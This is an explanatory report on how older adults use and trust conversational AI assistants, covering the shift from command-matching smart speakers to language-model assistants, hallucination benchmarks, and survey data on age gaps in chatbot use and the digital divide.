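# How older adults use and trust conversational AI assistants, and what this does to the digital divide

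## The assistants, their older users and the questions at issue

Conversational assistants are computer systems that answer questions or carry out requests in ordinary language, by voice or text. They include voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, which people mostly talk to through a smart speaker (a loudspeaker with microphones and an internet connection), and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Older adults (people aged 65 and over, unless a study sets another limit) use them to look things up, deal with letters and messages, and keep track of appointments and medicines. Researchers study which habits last once the device is no longer new, and how far older people accept answers they cannot easily check. They also study whether assistants that compose their own answers narrow or widen the gap between age groups in how much they benefit from digital technology.

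An average for "older adults" can hide important differences between individuals. The group aged 65 and over includes both a retired programmer who has used computers for forty years and a 92-year-old who has never owned one. It also includes people with mild cognitive impairment, a measurable decline in memory or thinking that is greater than usual for a person's age but less severe than dementia.

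### Two generations of assistant

Suppose someone asks a smart speaker, "Can I eat grapefruit with my cholesterol tablets?" The right answer depends on the tablet, because grapefruit raises blood levels of some statins, such as simvastatin, but has little effect on others, such as pravastatin.

In a smart speaker of the 2010s, a chip listens for a wake word such as "Alexa", and the device then sends the recording to the company's servers. Speech recognition software converts the sound into the most probable string of words. A second program compares that string with a fixed list of intents, the kinds of request the designers foresaw, such as setting a timer, playing a song or reporting the weather. It also picks out the details needed for the request, such as a time or a place. If it finds a match, the system fetches the data and inserts them into a ready-made sentence, which a synthetic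 voice reads out. The grapefruit question fits none of the everyday intents. At best, the system searches the web and the speaker reads out a sentence from one page. Otherwise, the user gets a stock apology.

Zubatiy, Pokharel and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*, look back on more than eight years of studies of conversational agents with over 100 participants. Users had to start every exchange with the command-matching speakers. Each exchange lasted one turn and succeeded only if the command matched an intent, a type of request the speaker was programmed to recognise. One participant told the speaker it was their 49th wedding anniversary, asked for gift ideas and got the reply "I don't know how to help with that". The speaker carried nothing over from one conversation to the next. Older participants tended to speak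 conversationally, which made their commands less likely to match.

In the newer assistants the early steps are much the same, although some models take in the sound directly and need no separate transcript. The difference comes after recognition. The words of the question go into a large language model, a system trained on very large amounts of text that composes its answers and does not pick them from a list. The company's standing instructions and the earlier turns of the conversation go in with them. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, the software selects one of the likelier ones and adds it to the text, and the calculation starts again. For a question x and an answer made of tokens y1 to yn, the probability of the whole answer is

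P(y | x) = P(y1 | x) × P(y2 | x, y1) × … × P(yn | x, y1, …, yn−1)

The model can also use tools, for instance to search the web or set a reminder, and the results are added to the text it works from. A good system would respond to the grapefruit question by asking which tablet the person takes, then continue from the reply. Zubatiy and colleagues, who are putting such assistants into an assisted living community, report conversations of more than five minutes with dozens of turns.

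Homes in late 2026 contain both generations of assistant. Amazon's newer one, Alexa+, runs on a large language model and left early access in Canada in June (Quintet, 2026, *Amazon Just Opened Alexa+ to All Canadians*). By October, Prime members could use it at no extra charge on Echo speakers and displays, on tablets, in an app and on the web (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). Japan got an early-access version only on 29 October, free at first, with a later charge of 3,000 yen a month for people without Prime (ケータイ Watch, 2026, *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料*).

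Google has moved more slowly. It began to offer Gemini for Home in autumn 2025 as an optional replacement for the older Google Assistant, which will stop working on smart speakers and displays on 2 August 2027, according to Schenck (2026) in *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*. Grush (2026) wrote in *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home* that owners have about eight months to switch or move to newer hardware. People who have spent years learning which phrases the old Assistant accepts will lose it next summer. Most of the long home studies with older people used the older kind of assistant, so their findings about commands and failures may not apply to what the same people will have at home a year from now.

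Company figures on the change are hard to interpret. When Amazon (2026) announced its new devices, it said that hundreds of millions of people were using the "new Alexa experiences" and that they talk to Alexa two to three times more. These figures cover customers of all ages, and more talk does not necessarily mean that users are more satisfied. In the home studies by Zubatiy and colleagues, some of the heaviest users were unhappy, and their counts were high because they kept repeating failed requests.

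### Why a fluent answer can be false

The formula above has no term for truth, but training on good text makes true continuations more likely in many cases, because true statements about common subjects appear often and agree with each other. The training text may contain little about a rare fact, and the model can still produce a grammatical sentence in the right tone with a plausible drug name. Developers call this a hallucination. A web search helps, but it can return a poor page, or the model can summarise a good one badly. If the speech recogniser gets a drug's name wrong, the listener may hear a correct answer about a different drug.

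The way developers test their models adds to the problem. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. If a guess has probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and declining earns none, so guessing is always the better strategy. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, adopt this explanation from earlier work and offer a test that subtracts a point for a wrong answer. A guess then earns p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, points on average, so guessing scores better than declining only when the guess is more likely right than wrong.

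Their test also yields a rate of guessing. The researchers work at Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. They built an automated system that draws questions from authoritative sources, in six fields that include health and law, and keeps those hard enough that only an expert would know the answers. The model has no web search and gets an instruction to answer only if it is confident. Another model grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The "hallucination rate" is the number of incorrect replies divided by the number of all replies that were not fully correct:

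incorrect ÷ (partly correct + incorrect + not attempted)

The current version has 3,000 questions, according to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' account of its methods. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that on this version OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had a rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol 55%, both at their highest effort setting. The rate covers only the questions a model did not get right, so it is not the share of all its answers that are false. Of every 100 such questions, Astra answered 59 wrongly and declined or partially answered the other 41.

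Models differ widely on this measure. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), from late October, lists 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Carbon got 58% of all questions right, so it gave wrong answers to about 5 in every 100. Opus 5.5 scored 48 on the firm's index, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. Combined with its 50% rate, that score implies roughly 65 right answers and 17 wrong ones per 100 questions. Opus 5.5 therefore got more questions right than Carbon but also gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

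The figures show that knowing the facts and declining to answer without them are separate abilities, and a listener cannot tell from the voice which of them a model has. The figures don't measure how often a smart speaker at home is wrong, because few people ask one expert-level questions, household assistants can search the web, and the model inside may not be one the firm tested.

A false answer is harder to catch when it is spoken. A page of search results shows several sources together, each with a publisher's name, so the reader can reread them, notice that two disagree and open a third. (Many search pages now begin with an AI-written summary but still include the links.) A smart speaker gives a single answer once, and the listener has to remember a detail such as the name of a drug while listening to the next sentence. Verification, which means checking an answer against another source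 before accepting it, usually requires a second device. Asking the speaker again does not count, since the question goes back to the same model. Keverenge (2026) reported in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats* that Google has begun to add web sources to answers on supported smart displays. Speakers without a screen cannot display these sources.

### Trust and reliance

Much of the argument about older people and AI is about whether they trust it too much, but "trust" can refer to a belief or a behaviour. In this report, trust is a person's belief or feeling that an assistant will give good answers, which researchers usually measure by asking. Reliance is what the person does with an answer, including accepting it, acting on it or changing their mind because of it. Someone can say they distrust AI and still take a medicine it suggests.

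Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, measured both trust in AI and reliance on it in 130 people, 74 of them aged 65 or over. Each participant judged two moral dilemmas about a runaway trolley and then read a counterargument written by ChatGPT. Low confidence in one's first judgment predicted who reversed it, but general trust in AI did not. The researchers estimated that the sample was large enough to detect an effect of about medium size, so they might have missed a weaker link between trust and reliance. Still, the result is reason enough not to infer one from the other.

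Overreliance is accepting wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts an assistant and how often it is right. A user can be well calibrated on average and still make many mistakes. If an assistant is right 80 times in 100, and a user accepts 80 of its 100 answers without knowing which are right, the user will on average accept 16 of the 20 wrong answers and reject 16 of the 80 right ones. That makes 32 mistakes, while a person who accepted every answer would make 20. Users need to tell right answers from wrong ones, through verification or prior knowledge, and a questionnaire about trust cannot measure that ability.

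Anthropomorphism, the attribution of human qualities such as intention or feeling to a machine, also influences trust. A pleasant voice that answers as "I" may encourage this. Experiments can test whether anthropomorphism also changes what people do with an answer.

### What theories of use and ageing predict

The technology acceptance model, which the information-systems researcher Fred Davis published in 1989, holds that people's use of a technology depends on how useful and how easy to use they expect it to be. Ease also has an indirect effect, because a tool that takes less effort seems more useful. Viswanath Venkatesh and colleagues added social influence and practical support to the model in 2003, and found that effort mattered more to older workers and beginners. Applied to assistants, this predicts that the move to large language models will markedly increase use among older people,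 since users no longer need to learn fixed phrases.

The prediction applies only to people who see a use for a talking speaker, because others will not keep using one however easy it is. A survey that measures perceived usefulness and use on the same day cannot show which led to the other, since people discover what a device is good for by using it. Short trials are also subject to the novelty effect, the extra use or enthusiasm that comes from a device being new and fades with time. The better test is to give the newer assistant to older people who gave up on the command-matching kind and log their use for many months. Use should settle at a steady level if difficulty was the obstacle, but drop again if they never had much to ask.

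Theories of cognitive ageing are more relevant to reliance. Processing speed, working memory, long-term memory and the ability to plan and switch between tasks decline with age, on average, while vocabulary and general knowledge hold up well. These changes could affect reliance in different directions. Older adults are likely to find it harder to hold a long spoken answer in mind and compare it with another. But someone who has cooked for sixty years will notice a wrong roasting time that a student would accept.

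Cognitive offloading means using something outside the head, such as a note, a reminder or an AI system, to reduce mental effort. Tamura and colleagues cite an experiment in which older adults set reminders more often than younger ones did, and they expected older people to rely more on AI too, especially those with lower cognitive functioning. But they also describe how the limited mental resources behind this prediction could instead lead older people to rely on AI less. Older adults tend to avoid thinking hard about matters of little personal importance. Weighing a counterargument and admitting that one's first view was mistaken takes hard thinking, so they might keep the view they had. Tamura and colleagues based their formal prediction on offloading because it offered the more direct link between cognitive decline and the use of AI output, and they call their tests exploratory.

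An experiment could test these explanations by giving older and younger participants a mixture of right and wrong answers, on familiar and unfamiliar subjects, and recording which answers each person accepted. If older people are offloading, they should accept more answers of both kinds, and those with the lowest cognitive scores should do so most. If they are saving effort, they should stick to their first opinion whether the advice is good or bad. If knowledge matters most, they should reject more wrong answers than younger participants on familiar subjects, but not on unfamiliar ones. Trolley dilemmas cannot supply this evidence because they have no correct answer, so a change of mind cannot be classed as either overreliance or sensible reconsideration.

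### Two predictions about the digital divide

The digital divide is inequality in digital technology, and researchers distinguish three levels of it. The first is access to a device and a connection. The second is skills and kinds of use. The third is the benefit people get from that use, such as money saved, a form filled in correctly or a health problem dealt with sooner.

One view is that assistants that understand plain language remove barriers, so the people who struggled most with earlier technology have the most to gain. A person who cannot find the right menu, or does not know which words to type into a search box, can say what they want. People with stiff fingers or poor sight can speak instead of typing. A chatbot can rewrite a letter from the tax office in everyday language.

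The opposing view is that assistants change which skills are useful, but the people who had the old skills also have the new ones. Users still have to think of asking, give the relevant details (such as which tablet they have), notice when an answer does not fit and know where to check it. Education and long experience with computers help with all of this. Money also helps, because it pays for subscriptions and for newer hardware when a company retires the old system.

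Both could be right at different levels. If a free assistant is added to speakers that people already own, the gap in access may shrink while the gap in benefits grows. If a survey included only the question "have you ever used it?", its results would look like success. Younger people also often take up a technology first, so a wide gap in one year may be temporary or the start of a lasting difference, and only repeated measurement can show which.

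The clearest test would be to give people with different levels of digital skill real tasks, such as understanding a benefits letter, and let a randomly chosen half use an assistant. The least skilled should improve most if the barrier view is right, and those who were already doing well should improve most if the skills view is right. The test needs to compare older people with each other as well as with younger people, because the gap between the retired programmer and the 92-year-old may be wider than any gap between age groups.

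### Ageing, birth cohort and education

Even a clear difference between age groups does not show what caused it. A 75-year-old in 2026 has an older body and brain than a 25-year-old, but was also born in 1951 and reached middle age before most homes had the internet. The second difference is one of birth cohort, the group of people born around the same time, and it would remain if ageing had no effect on the mind.

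A single survey cannot separate the effects of age from those of generation, because age is the survey year minus the year of birth. In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) showed 1,485 American adults aged 18 to 77 a simulated assistant and tested whether a steady trend with age or a set of steps between generations fitted their ratings better. The steps fitted slightly better for a single rating of trustworthiness, but the steady trend did for a score built from questions such as whether the system was honest and unbiased. The comparison describes the shape of the differences but says little about their source, because ageing can have uneven effects and cohorts can differ gradually from one birth year to the next.

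Schooling and income are correlated with both. In the trolley experiment, all the younger participants were university students, while 26 of the 74 older ones had no education beyond high school, so a difference between the groups could come from education as easily as from age. Cohn and colleagues could partly check for this. Older people in their data rated the system as more competent, but the link with age was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for education, race, ethnicity and gender. The youngest generation's lower trust remained significant after the same adjustment. Everyone in the sample had used voice technology before, and the researchers left out the generation born before 1946, so the results don't cover people in their eighties or those who have avoided such devices.

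The age at which people count as older also varies between studies. Cohn and colleagues list earlier work in which younger people trusted voice assistants more than older people did, and other work in which they had less trust in self-driving cars, a clinician agent and a customer-service chatbot. The "older" group in the voice assistant study was aged 40 to 60, while the younger group in one of the self-driving car studies included people up to 51.

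Whether the gap closes depends on its cause. If it comes from birth cohort, it should shrink as people who have used computers all their working lives pass 65. If it comes from ageing, each generation will meet it in turn, including people who now find the technology easy. If it comes from schooling and income, it will appear within every age group. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to ask the same questions over many years, so that they can compare the 70-year-olds of 2026 with those of 2036 and also follow individuals as they age. Some doubt will remain even then, because events such as Google's withdrawal of its old Assistant in 2027 affect all ages at once. Since age is calendar year minus birth year, no data set can separate the effects of the three without an added assumption.

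## Surveys and tracking data: who uses assistants and whether the age gap is closing

The fullest recent figures on age and chatbot use come from the United States. Pew Research Center's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) draws on a survey of 5,119 adults from a standing, nationally representative panel, carried out from 17 to 23 February 2026. Of those aged 65 and over, 23% said they ever use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot, compared with 66% of adults under 30.

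| Share of US adults who… | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ever use chatbots | 66% | 61% | 42% | 23% |
| use them daily | 31% | 34% | 19% | 7% |
| search for information with them | 54% | 53% | 37% | 20% |
| get medical advice from them | 27% | 25% | 17% | 11% |
| feel very or extremely confident using them | 31% | 23% | 12% | 6% |
| read AI summaries above search results | 72% | 68% | 59% | 38% |
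| have a smart speaker | 33% | 41% | 36% | 24% |

Each row counts everyone in the age group, so the small number of older chatbot users also lowers the figures for daily use, purposes and confidence. Dividing by the share who use chatbots gives figures for users alone. Of chatbot users aged 65 and over, 87% search for information with them (20 ÷ 23), compared with 82% of users under 30, and 48% get medical advice from them, compared with 41%. These results could be two or three points out because the published figures are whole percentages. Older people who take up chatbots seem to look things up with them as readily as younger users do, but only 30% use one every day, compared with 47% of users under 30, and 26% feel very or extremely confident, compared with 47%.

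Survey questions about chatbots also miss much of older people's contact with generative AI (systems that compose text, images or sound). More people over 65 read the AI summaries on search pages than use chatbots, and another 14% weren't sure whether they read them. People can read these summaries without signing up or knowing that a language model wrote them. The age gap is also much smaller for smart speakers than for chatbots. As Amazon and Google replace the software in speakers that people already own, some older people will start talking to a large language model without having chosen to.

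### Has the gap narrowed since 2024?

Pew Research Center put a similar question to Americans in 2024, which allows a comparison over time.

| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Use at 18–29 | 55% | 66% |
| Use at 30–49 | 41% | 61% |
| Use at 65+ | 12% | 23% |
| Gap between 18–29 and 65+, in percentage points | 43 | 43 |
| Odds ratio, 18–29 to 65+ | 9.0 | 6.5 |
| Gap between 30–49 and 65+, in percentage points | 29 | 38 |
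| Odds ratio, 30–49 to 65+ | 5.1 | 5.2 |

In percentage points, the gap between the youngest and oldest adults has not changed. The odds ratio gives a different result. The odds of being a user are the share of users, p, divided by the share of non-users:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

The odds of use among people aged 65 and over rose from 0.14 (0.12 ÷ 0.88) in 2024 to 0.30 (0.23 ÷ 0.77) in 2026. Among adults under 30, they rose from 1.22 to 1.94. The ratio of the younger group's odds to the older group's fell from 9.0 to 6.5, so by this measure the gap narrowed by more than a quarter. Compared with people aged 30 to 49, however, the oldest group fell nine percentage points further behind, while the odds ratio stayed at about 5.

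The odds ratio between the two age groups has the same size whether one counts users or non-users. A ratio of percentages is easier to explain, but its trend can depend on which group one counts. Adults under 30 were 4.6 times as likely as the over-65s to use chatbots in 2024 and 2.9 times as likely in 2026, so the gap appears to be narrowing rapidly. But the over-65s were 2.0 times as likely as adults under 30 to be non-users in 2024 and 2.3 times as likely in 2026, so by this measure the gap appears to be widening.

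Points and odds can disagree because of the way new technologies usually spread. Uptake is slow while few people know about a product, fastest when about half of them have it, and slow again when only the reluctant are left. Plotted against time, the share of users forms a stretched S. The simplest curve of this kind is the logistic curve:

p(t) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

Here p(t) is the share of the group using the technology at time t, m is the date at which half the group uses it, and k sets the speed of adoption. The odds of use equal e^(k(t − m)), so they grow by the same proportion every year. If an older group follows the same curve L years later, its odds are e^(k(t − m − L)). The odds ratio between the groups is then e^(kL), which stays constant as long as the delay does.

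The percentage-point gap between the age groups widens and then narrows, even though the older group stays the same number of years behind. With an odds ratio of 5.2, about 5% of the older group use assistants when 20% of the younger group do, 31% when 70% do, and 63% when 90% do. The gap grows from 15 points to 39, then shrinks to 27.

The figures for people aged 30 to 49 and those over 65 fit this pattern well. Between the two surveys, the odds of using a chatbot grew by a factor of 2.3 in the younger group and 2.2 in the older one. The older group appears to lag by roughly three to four years, about twice the time between the surveys. If this delay holds, the 38-point gap is close to its maximum and will shrink as fewer non-users remain in the younger group.

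Among adults under 30, the odds grew by a factor of only 1.6, so the odds ratio between them and the over-65s fell. Using a logistic curve means assuming that everyone eventually takes up the technology. If a quarter of young adults never want a chatbot, 66% is already near their limit, and the odds ratio would fall even if older people were not taking up chatbots any faster than before.

Two surveys are too few to test the model, since a logistic curve can pass through any two points. Chance could also explain some of the fall from 9.0 to 6.5. If each age group had 1,000 people in each survey, sampling error alone would leave the true fall between about 2% and 46%. Weighting the answers to match the population would widen that range.

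Pew Research Center also changed its question. In 2024 it asked whether people had ever used a chatbot, but only if they had heard at least a little about chatbots. In 2026 it asked whether people ever use one. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up would have said yes to the old question but might say no to the new one, so the figures may understate real growth. On the other hand, the old filter would have missed people who used Copilot without knowing the word "chatbot". The filter probably affected older people more, because even in 2026 only 70% of them had heard anything about chatbots, compared with 95% of adults under 30. The changes could therefore have made the gap appear to close faster or more slowly than it did.

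### Does a delay end in catching up?

Older adults' use of some earlier technologies has risen sharply. In Japan, the share of people in their 60s using LINE, the country's main messaging app, rose from 11.3% in 2014 to 91.1% in 2024, according to government figures reported in the telecommunications magazine New Breeze (2026). In the United States, AARP, a membership organisation for people over 50, found that smartphone ownership in that age group rose from 55% in 2016 to 90% in 2025.

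The oldest adults are less likely to use the internet at all. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) surveyed 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026. It found that 95% of all adults had been online in the last three months, compared with 78% of those aged 75 to 84 and 46% of those aged 85 and over. Among people aged 65 and over, 17% were offline and did not want to be online, and another 2% were offline but wanted to be. In Austria, internet use at ages 65 to 84 rose from 69% to 75% in two years, while use at ages 16 to 64 had been above 95% for years (Statistik Austria, 2025). Internet use among older Austrians still depends strongly on their education.

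Chatbots could follow either path, but LINE is probably too hopeful a comparison. Older people have a growing reason to use a messaging app as their friends and family join, since it becomes more useful to them and staying out means missing the family's messages. A chatbot doesn't become more useful to them when people they know start using one.

The LINE figures also compare different people, because everyone in their 60s in 2024 had been in their 50s ten years earlier. The rise therefore includes both people who took up the app late and people who already used it when they turned 60. *Digital Gender Gap in the Second Half of Life Is Declining*, a study of internet use in Germany from 2014 to 2021, similarly says its results probably reflect both new adoption and the ageing of cohorts with more experience of technology.

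Over two years, people aging into the 65-and-over group matter much less. Roughly one in eight of the Americans who were 65 or over in early 2026 had been under 65 two years before. If 42% of these newcomers use chatbots, the rate Pew Research Center found at ages 50 to 64, they contribute about 5 percentage points to the group's 23% usage rate. Use among the rest is then about 20%, still well above the 12% of 2024. Most of the rise must therefore come from people who were already over 65 and took up chatbots during those two years.

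AARP also found AI use growing quickly among people over 50. In its online survey of September and October 2025, 30% used AI, up from 18% a year earlier. But 59% had no interest in platforms such as ChatGPT or Copilot. If many of them stay uninterested, AI use in this age group will level off well below the 90% that smartphones have reached.

### Other questions and other countries

The reported share of older people who use AI depends heavily on what the survey question counts as AI. Only 19% of Americans over 50 in AARP's technology survey used platforms such as ChatGPT or Copilot. Eight months earlier, *Artificial Intelligence Use and Views* (Solway, Brewer and colleagues, 2025) had found that 55% of 2,883 Americans over 50 had ever used AI that one speaks or types to, a description that also covers Siri and Alexa. In AARP's *Navigating the World of AI* (2026), about eight in ten people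 over 50 had used some form of AI, and one respondent gave Netflix recommendations as an example. These figures are compatible because they count different things, but plotting the 19% and the 55% on one chart would falsely suggest a decline in use.

The same caution applies to comparisons between countries. Eurostat's *Use of artificial intelligence by individuals* (2026) has figures for the European Union in 2025, the first year its household survey covered AI. In South Korea, the Seoul AI Foundation interviewed 5,500 Seoul residents in person, 2,500 of them aged 55 and over, according to The Korea Times' *AI use triples among Seoul residents, but generational divide persists* (2026). Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications surveyed people in four countries for *個人におけるAI利用* (2026), a chapter of its annual white paper. The table compares a young group with the oldest group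 with a comparable figure, and gives the odds ratio, calculated as above.

| Place and source | Question | Younger group | Older group | Gap in points | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Eurostat | Generative AI in last 3 months | 64% (16–24) | 7% (65–74) | 57 | 24 |
| UK, DSIT | Generative AI in last 3 months | 75% or more (under 45) | 18% (75–84) | 57 or more | 14 or more |
| Seoul, The Korea Times | Ever used generative AI | 64% (19–54) | 12% (55+) | 52 | 13 |
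| Japan, 総務省 | Ever used generative AI | 78% (20–29) | 34% (60–69) | 45 | 7 |
| United States, 総務省 | Ever used generative AI | 91% (20–29) | 51% (60–69) | 40 | 10 |
| Germany, 総務省 | Ever used generative AI | 94% (20–29) | 45% (60–69) | 49 | 20 |
| China, 総務省 | Ever used generative AI | 98% (20–29) | 87% (60–69) | 12 | 8 |

Young people use generative AI more than older people in all of these places, but the size of the gap is much less certain. The figures from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (総務省) are probably too high, because it drew its respondents from a commercial online survey company's panels. Everyone on such a panel is online and used to filling in web forms, which is less typical of people in their 60s than of people in their 20s. The ministry's survey found that 51% of Americans in their 60s had used generative AI, while Pew Research Center found that only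 42% of Americans aged 50 to 64, most of whom are younger, used chatbots.

The white paper's headline figures for Japan, a rise from 26.7% to 58.8% in one year, also overstate the growth in generative AI use. The latest survey added people aged 15 to 19, of whom 91.7% had used generative AI. Among people aged 20 and over, the figure was 52.2%. The ministry also set equal quotas for each of the six age groups, so the 58.8% gives people in their late teens as much weight as people in their 60s, although Japan has far more people in their 60s.

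If the Chinese figures are roughly right, they show that percentage-point gaps can mislead. The age gap is 12 points in China and 45 in Japan, but the odds ratios are 8 and 7. Older Chinese people may be just as far behind the young as older Japanese people are, even though use is higher in both age groups in China. However, the Chinese odds ratio depends on very few people, because only 1.9% of those in their 20s had never used generative AI.

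The Japanese data on frequency of use agree with the American data. Of people in their 20s who had used generative AI, 38% did so almost every day, compared with 12% of those in their 60s. But that 12% is only about eight people, because the Japanese sample had 206 people in each age group (1,236 in total) and about 69 of those in their 60s had used generative AI.

The UK survey is the best of these for studying the very old. Eurostat's survey stops at age 74 and the Japanese ministry's at 69, when many people are still healthy and some still work. DSIT set no upper age limit, and it sent paper questionnaires to addresses where it expected everyone to be 65 or over. It found that 18% of people aged 75 to 84 used generative AI, compared with 8% of those aged 85 and over. Only about one in five of the adults it approached responded. People with little interest in technology may have been less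 willing to fill in a survey about it, so even these figures may be too high.

DSIT does not count people as users of generative AI if the only AI they use is a robotic device or a voice assistant such as Siri or Alexa. This made sense when voice assistants matched commands to a list, but it will soon lead to miscounting because assistants such as Alexa+ now use large language models. A 90-year-old who talks to Alexa+ every day would be counted as a non-user.

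Only some of the figures outside the United States can be compared with an earlier wave. In Seoul, use among all residents rose from 15.4% in 2023 to 43.2% in 2025. In South Korea as a whole, it rose from 33.3% in 2024 to 44.5% in 2025, according to the science ministry's survey of 50,750 people, reported by Digital Today. Neither report gives the earlier figures by age. The EU and UK government surveys have each included their AI questions only once, so changes in the age gap there can't be calculated until the next waves.

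### How much of the gap is due to age?

Older people have had less schooling on average and are less likely to be online, which could explain part of the age gap. A rough check using UK figures indicates that schooling cannot explain all of it. In the DSIT survey, 75% of people with a degree had used generative AI in the last three months, compared with 19% of people with no qualifications. If qualifications alone explained the gap, an age group in which nobody had any would still have a rate of 19%. The actual rates were 18% at ages 75 to 84 and 8% at 85 and over, although many people of these ages have qualifications.

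Lack of internet access explains even less. Of people aged 75 to 84, 78% were online and 18% used generative AI. If the rest went online and took up AI at the same rate, the share of users would rise to about 23%, still more than 50 points below the rate for adults under 45. Even this estimate is generous, because people still offline at that age are unlikely to be as keen on chatbots as those already online.

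To separate these influences properly, researchers need individual records. *Characteristics of ChatGPT users from Germany* (Kacperski, Ulloa and colleagues, 2025) combined a questionnaire with web-tracking data from 1,367 participants. They had agreed to have software on their computers and phones log every web address they visited. The data cover 1 December 2022, the day after ChatGPT's launch, to the end of October 2023. A visit to ChatGPT's website counted as use, so the results do not depend on what people remember or how they understand the word "chatbot". Only 161 people, about 12%, visited the site, and half of those did so four times or fewer.

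The researchers began with 48 characteristics, including schooling, income, family, media skills, political activity and time online. They drew 1,000 random halves of the sample and fitted a lasso regression to each, which reduces the weight of unhelpful predictors to zero. They then fitted a logistic regression using the characteristics that kept a nonzero weight in at least half of the runs, plus those named in their hypotheses. This regression estimates how the odds of using ChatGPT change with one characteristic while the others stay the same.

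Each increase of about 12.6 years in age (one standard deviation) roughly halved the odds of using ChatGPT (odds ratio 0.51, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.63), after controlling for gender, education, income, type of residence, self-rated media skill and time online. A one-standard-deviation increase in education raised the odds by 23%, and income had no clear effect. Among ChatGPT users, older people made 27% fewer visits for each standard deviation increase in age and returned during fewer weeks. Education made no clear difference to either.

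If the effect of age is equally strong at every age, a 70-year-old's odds of having used ChatGPT would be about one eleventh of those of a 25-year-old with the same schooling, income, media skill and internet habits. That gap is as large as the unadjusted gaps in the American surveys, so a large age difference remains after adjustment. The share of the original difference that remains is unknown, because the main regression table has no model with age alone. The estimate for 70-year-olds also rests on little data. Only 80 participants were over 65, and at the sample's overall rate fewer than ten of them would have used ChatGPT.

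Several features of the design probably make the age effect look smaller than it is. Everyone in the panel was online and willing to be tracked, so the study leaves out the older people who use technology least. Kacperski and colleagues installed the software on personal devices, so they missed most use at work, which would mainly add younger users. They also held time online constant. If people go online less as they get older, and so come across ChatGPT less, that is part of the age gap, but it appears in the model as an effect of internet use.

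The study also dates from ChatGPT's first eleven months, when all its users were early adopters. Nobody has published a comparable analysis of tracking data from 2025 or 2026 with enough people over 65, so it is unclear whether age still has such a strong effect now that chatbots are common.

### From use to skill

Most surveys count someone as a user even if they have asked ChatGPT only one question. DSIT asked online respondents who use generative AI to rate their own ability. Among those aged 16 to 19, 79% felt they could at least use common tools efficiently, compared with 19% of those aged 75 to 84. Multiplying these figures by the share of each age group that uses generative AI gives at least 59% of everyone aged 16 to 19 and about 3% of everyone aged 75 to 84. The teenagers are at least four times as likely to use generative AI, but about seventeen times as likely to feel able to use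 it efficiently. By this measure, the second level of the digital divide, in skills, is much wider than the first.

These are self-ratings, however, and older people may be more modest. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, has compared confidence with ability, though not for AI. In its *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), 89% of adults felt confident online. When asked to judge a fake social media profile, people aged 16 to 24 did best, and those aged 25 to 44 were the most likely to misjudge it, although they are very active online. A similar test with AI answers, given to both teenagers and people over 75, would show how much of the gap in self-rated ability is real.

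The Seoul survey scored residents' general digital skills instead of relying on self-description. The Korea Times reports that older residents scored about 64% of the overall average for using devices and services. The survey also introduced an index of AI literacy, in which residents as a whole scored lowest on evaluating AI output critically, with 68.7 out of 100. The published summary does not break that index down by age.

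In *The artificial intelligence divide* (*New Media & Society*, 2025), Wang and colleagues found that people in the groups with the least AI knowledge and skill were more likely to be older, less educated and less able to protect their privacy, according to Seifert's summary in *Generative AI in aging societies* (2026). Age could affect knowledge and skill directly, but older people could also be in these groups because of their schooling. Seifert also cites *On the verge of a digital divide in the use of generative AI?* (Suárez and García-Mariñoso, 2025) to support tailoring AI courses to people's education, health, income and earlier experience of technology. If those differences matter as much as age, a course designed for "the over-65s" will suit only some of them.

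### The double divide

Seifert, who works at a Swiss school of social work, draws on these studies to argue that older people face a double divide. One half is a participation divide, which has four layers. People need access to generative AI, knowledge of what to ask it and what to keep private, an understanding that its fluent answers are plausible but unverified, and the ability to judge whether a text, picture or voice is genuine. Someone who has access can still lose out at the third layer by trusting a wrong answer.

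The other half is a representation divide between how varied later life is and how narrowly AI systems portray it. If a chatbot or image generator keeps linking old age with frailty, loneliness and dependence, it leaves out older people who are politically active, in paid work or in love. Seifert argues that the two halves reinforce each other. Older people who never see competent AI users their own age may be less inclined to try the systems. Developers then have less data and feedback reflecting older people's language and preferences, so the portrayals stay poor.

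The article presents no new data, and the evidence for its claims is uneven. Good evidence, including the German tracking study Seifert cites, shows that older people use generative AI less. For the layers about understanding and judging answers, the cited work shows that older people have less knowledge and skill on average. Determining whether they accept more wrong answers than younger people do requires experiments. On representation, Seifert cites a comparison of AI-generated images from two dates, which found that imbalances in the kinds of people shown persisted. Seifert points out that such studies do not establish how widely the images circulate or whether seeing them changes attitudes.

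The reinforcing loop is the most original part of the argument and has the least support. No study in the article tracks whether older people who see a stereotyped picture then decide not to use a chatbot. Use among Americans over 65 nearly doubled between 2024 and 2026, so any discouragement did not prevent the rise, though it could still have slowed it. An experiment could randomly assign older people to see either narrow or varied portrayals of old age, offer them all a chatbot and log their use over the following months.

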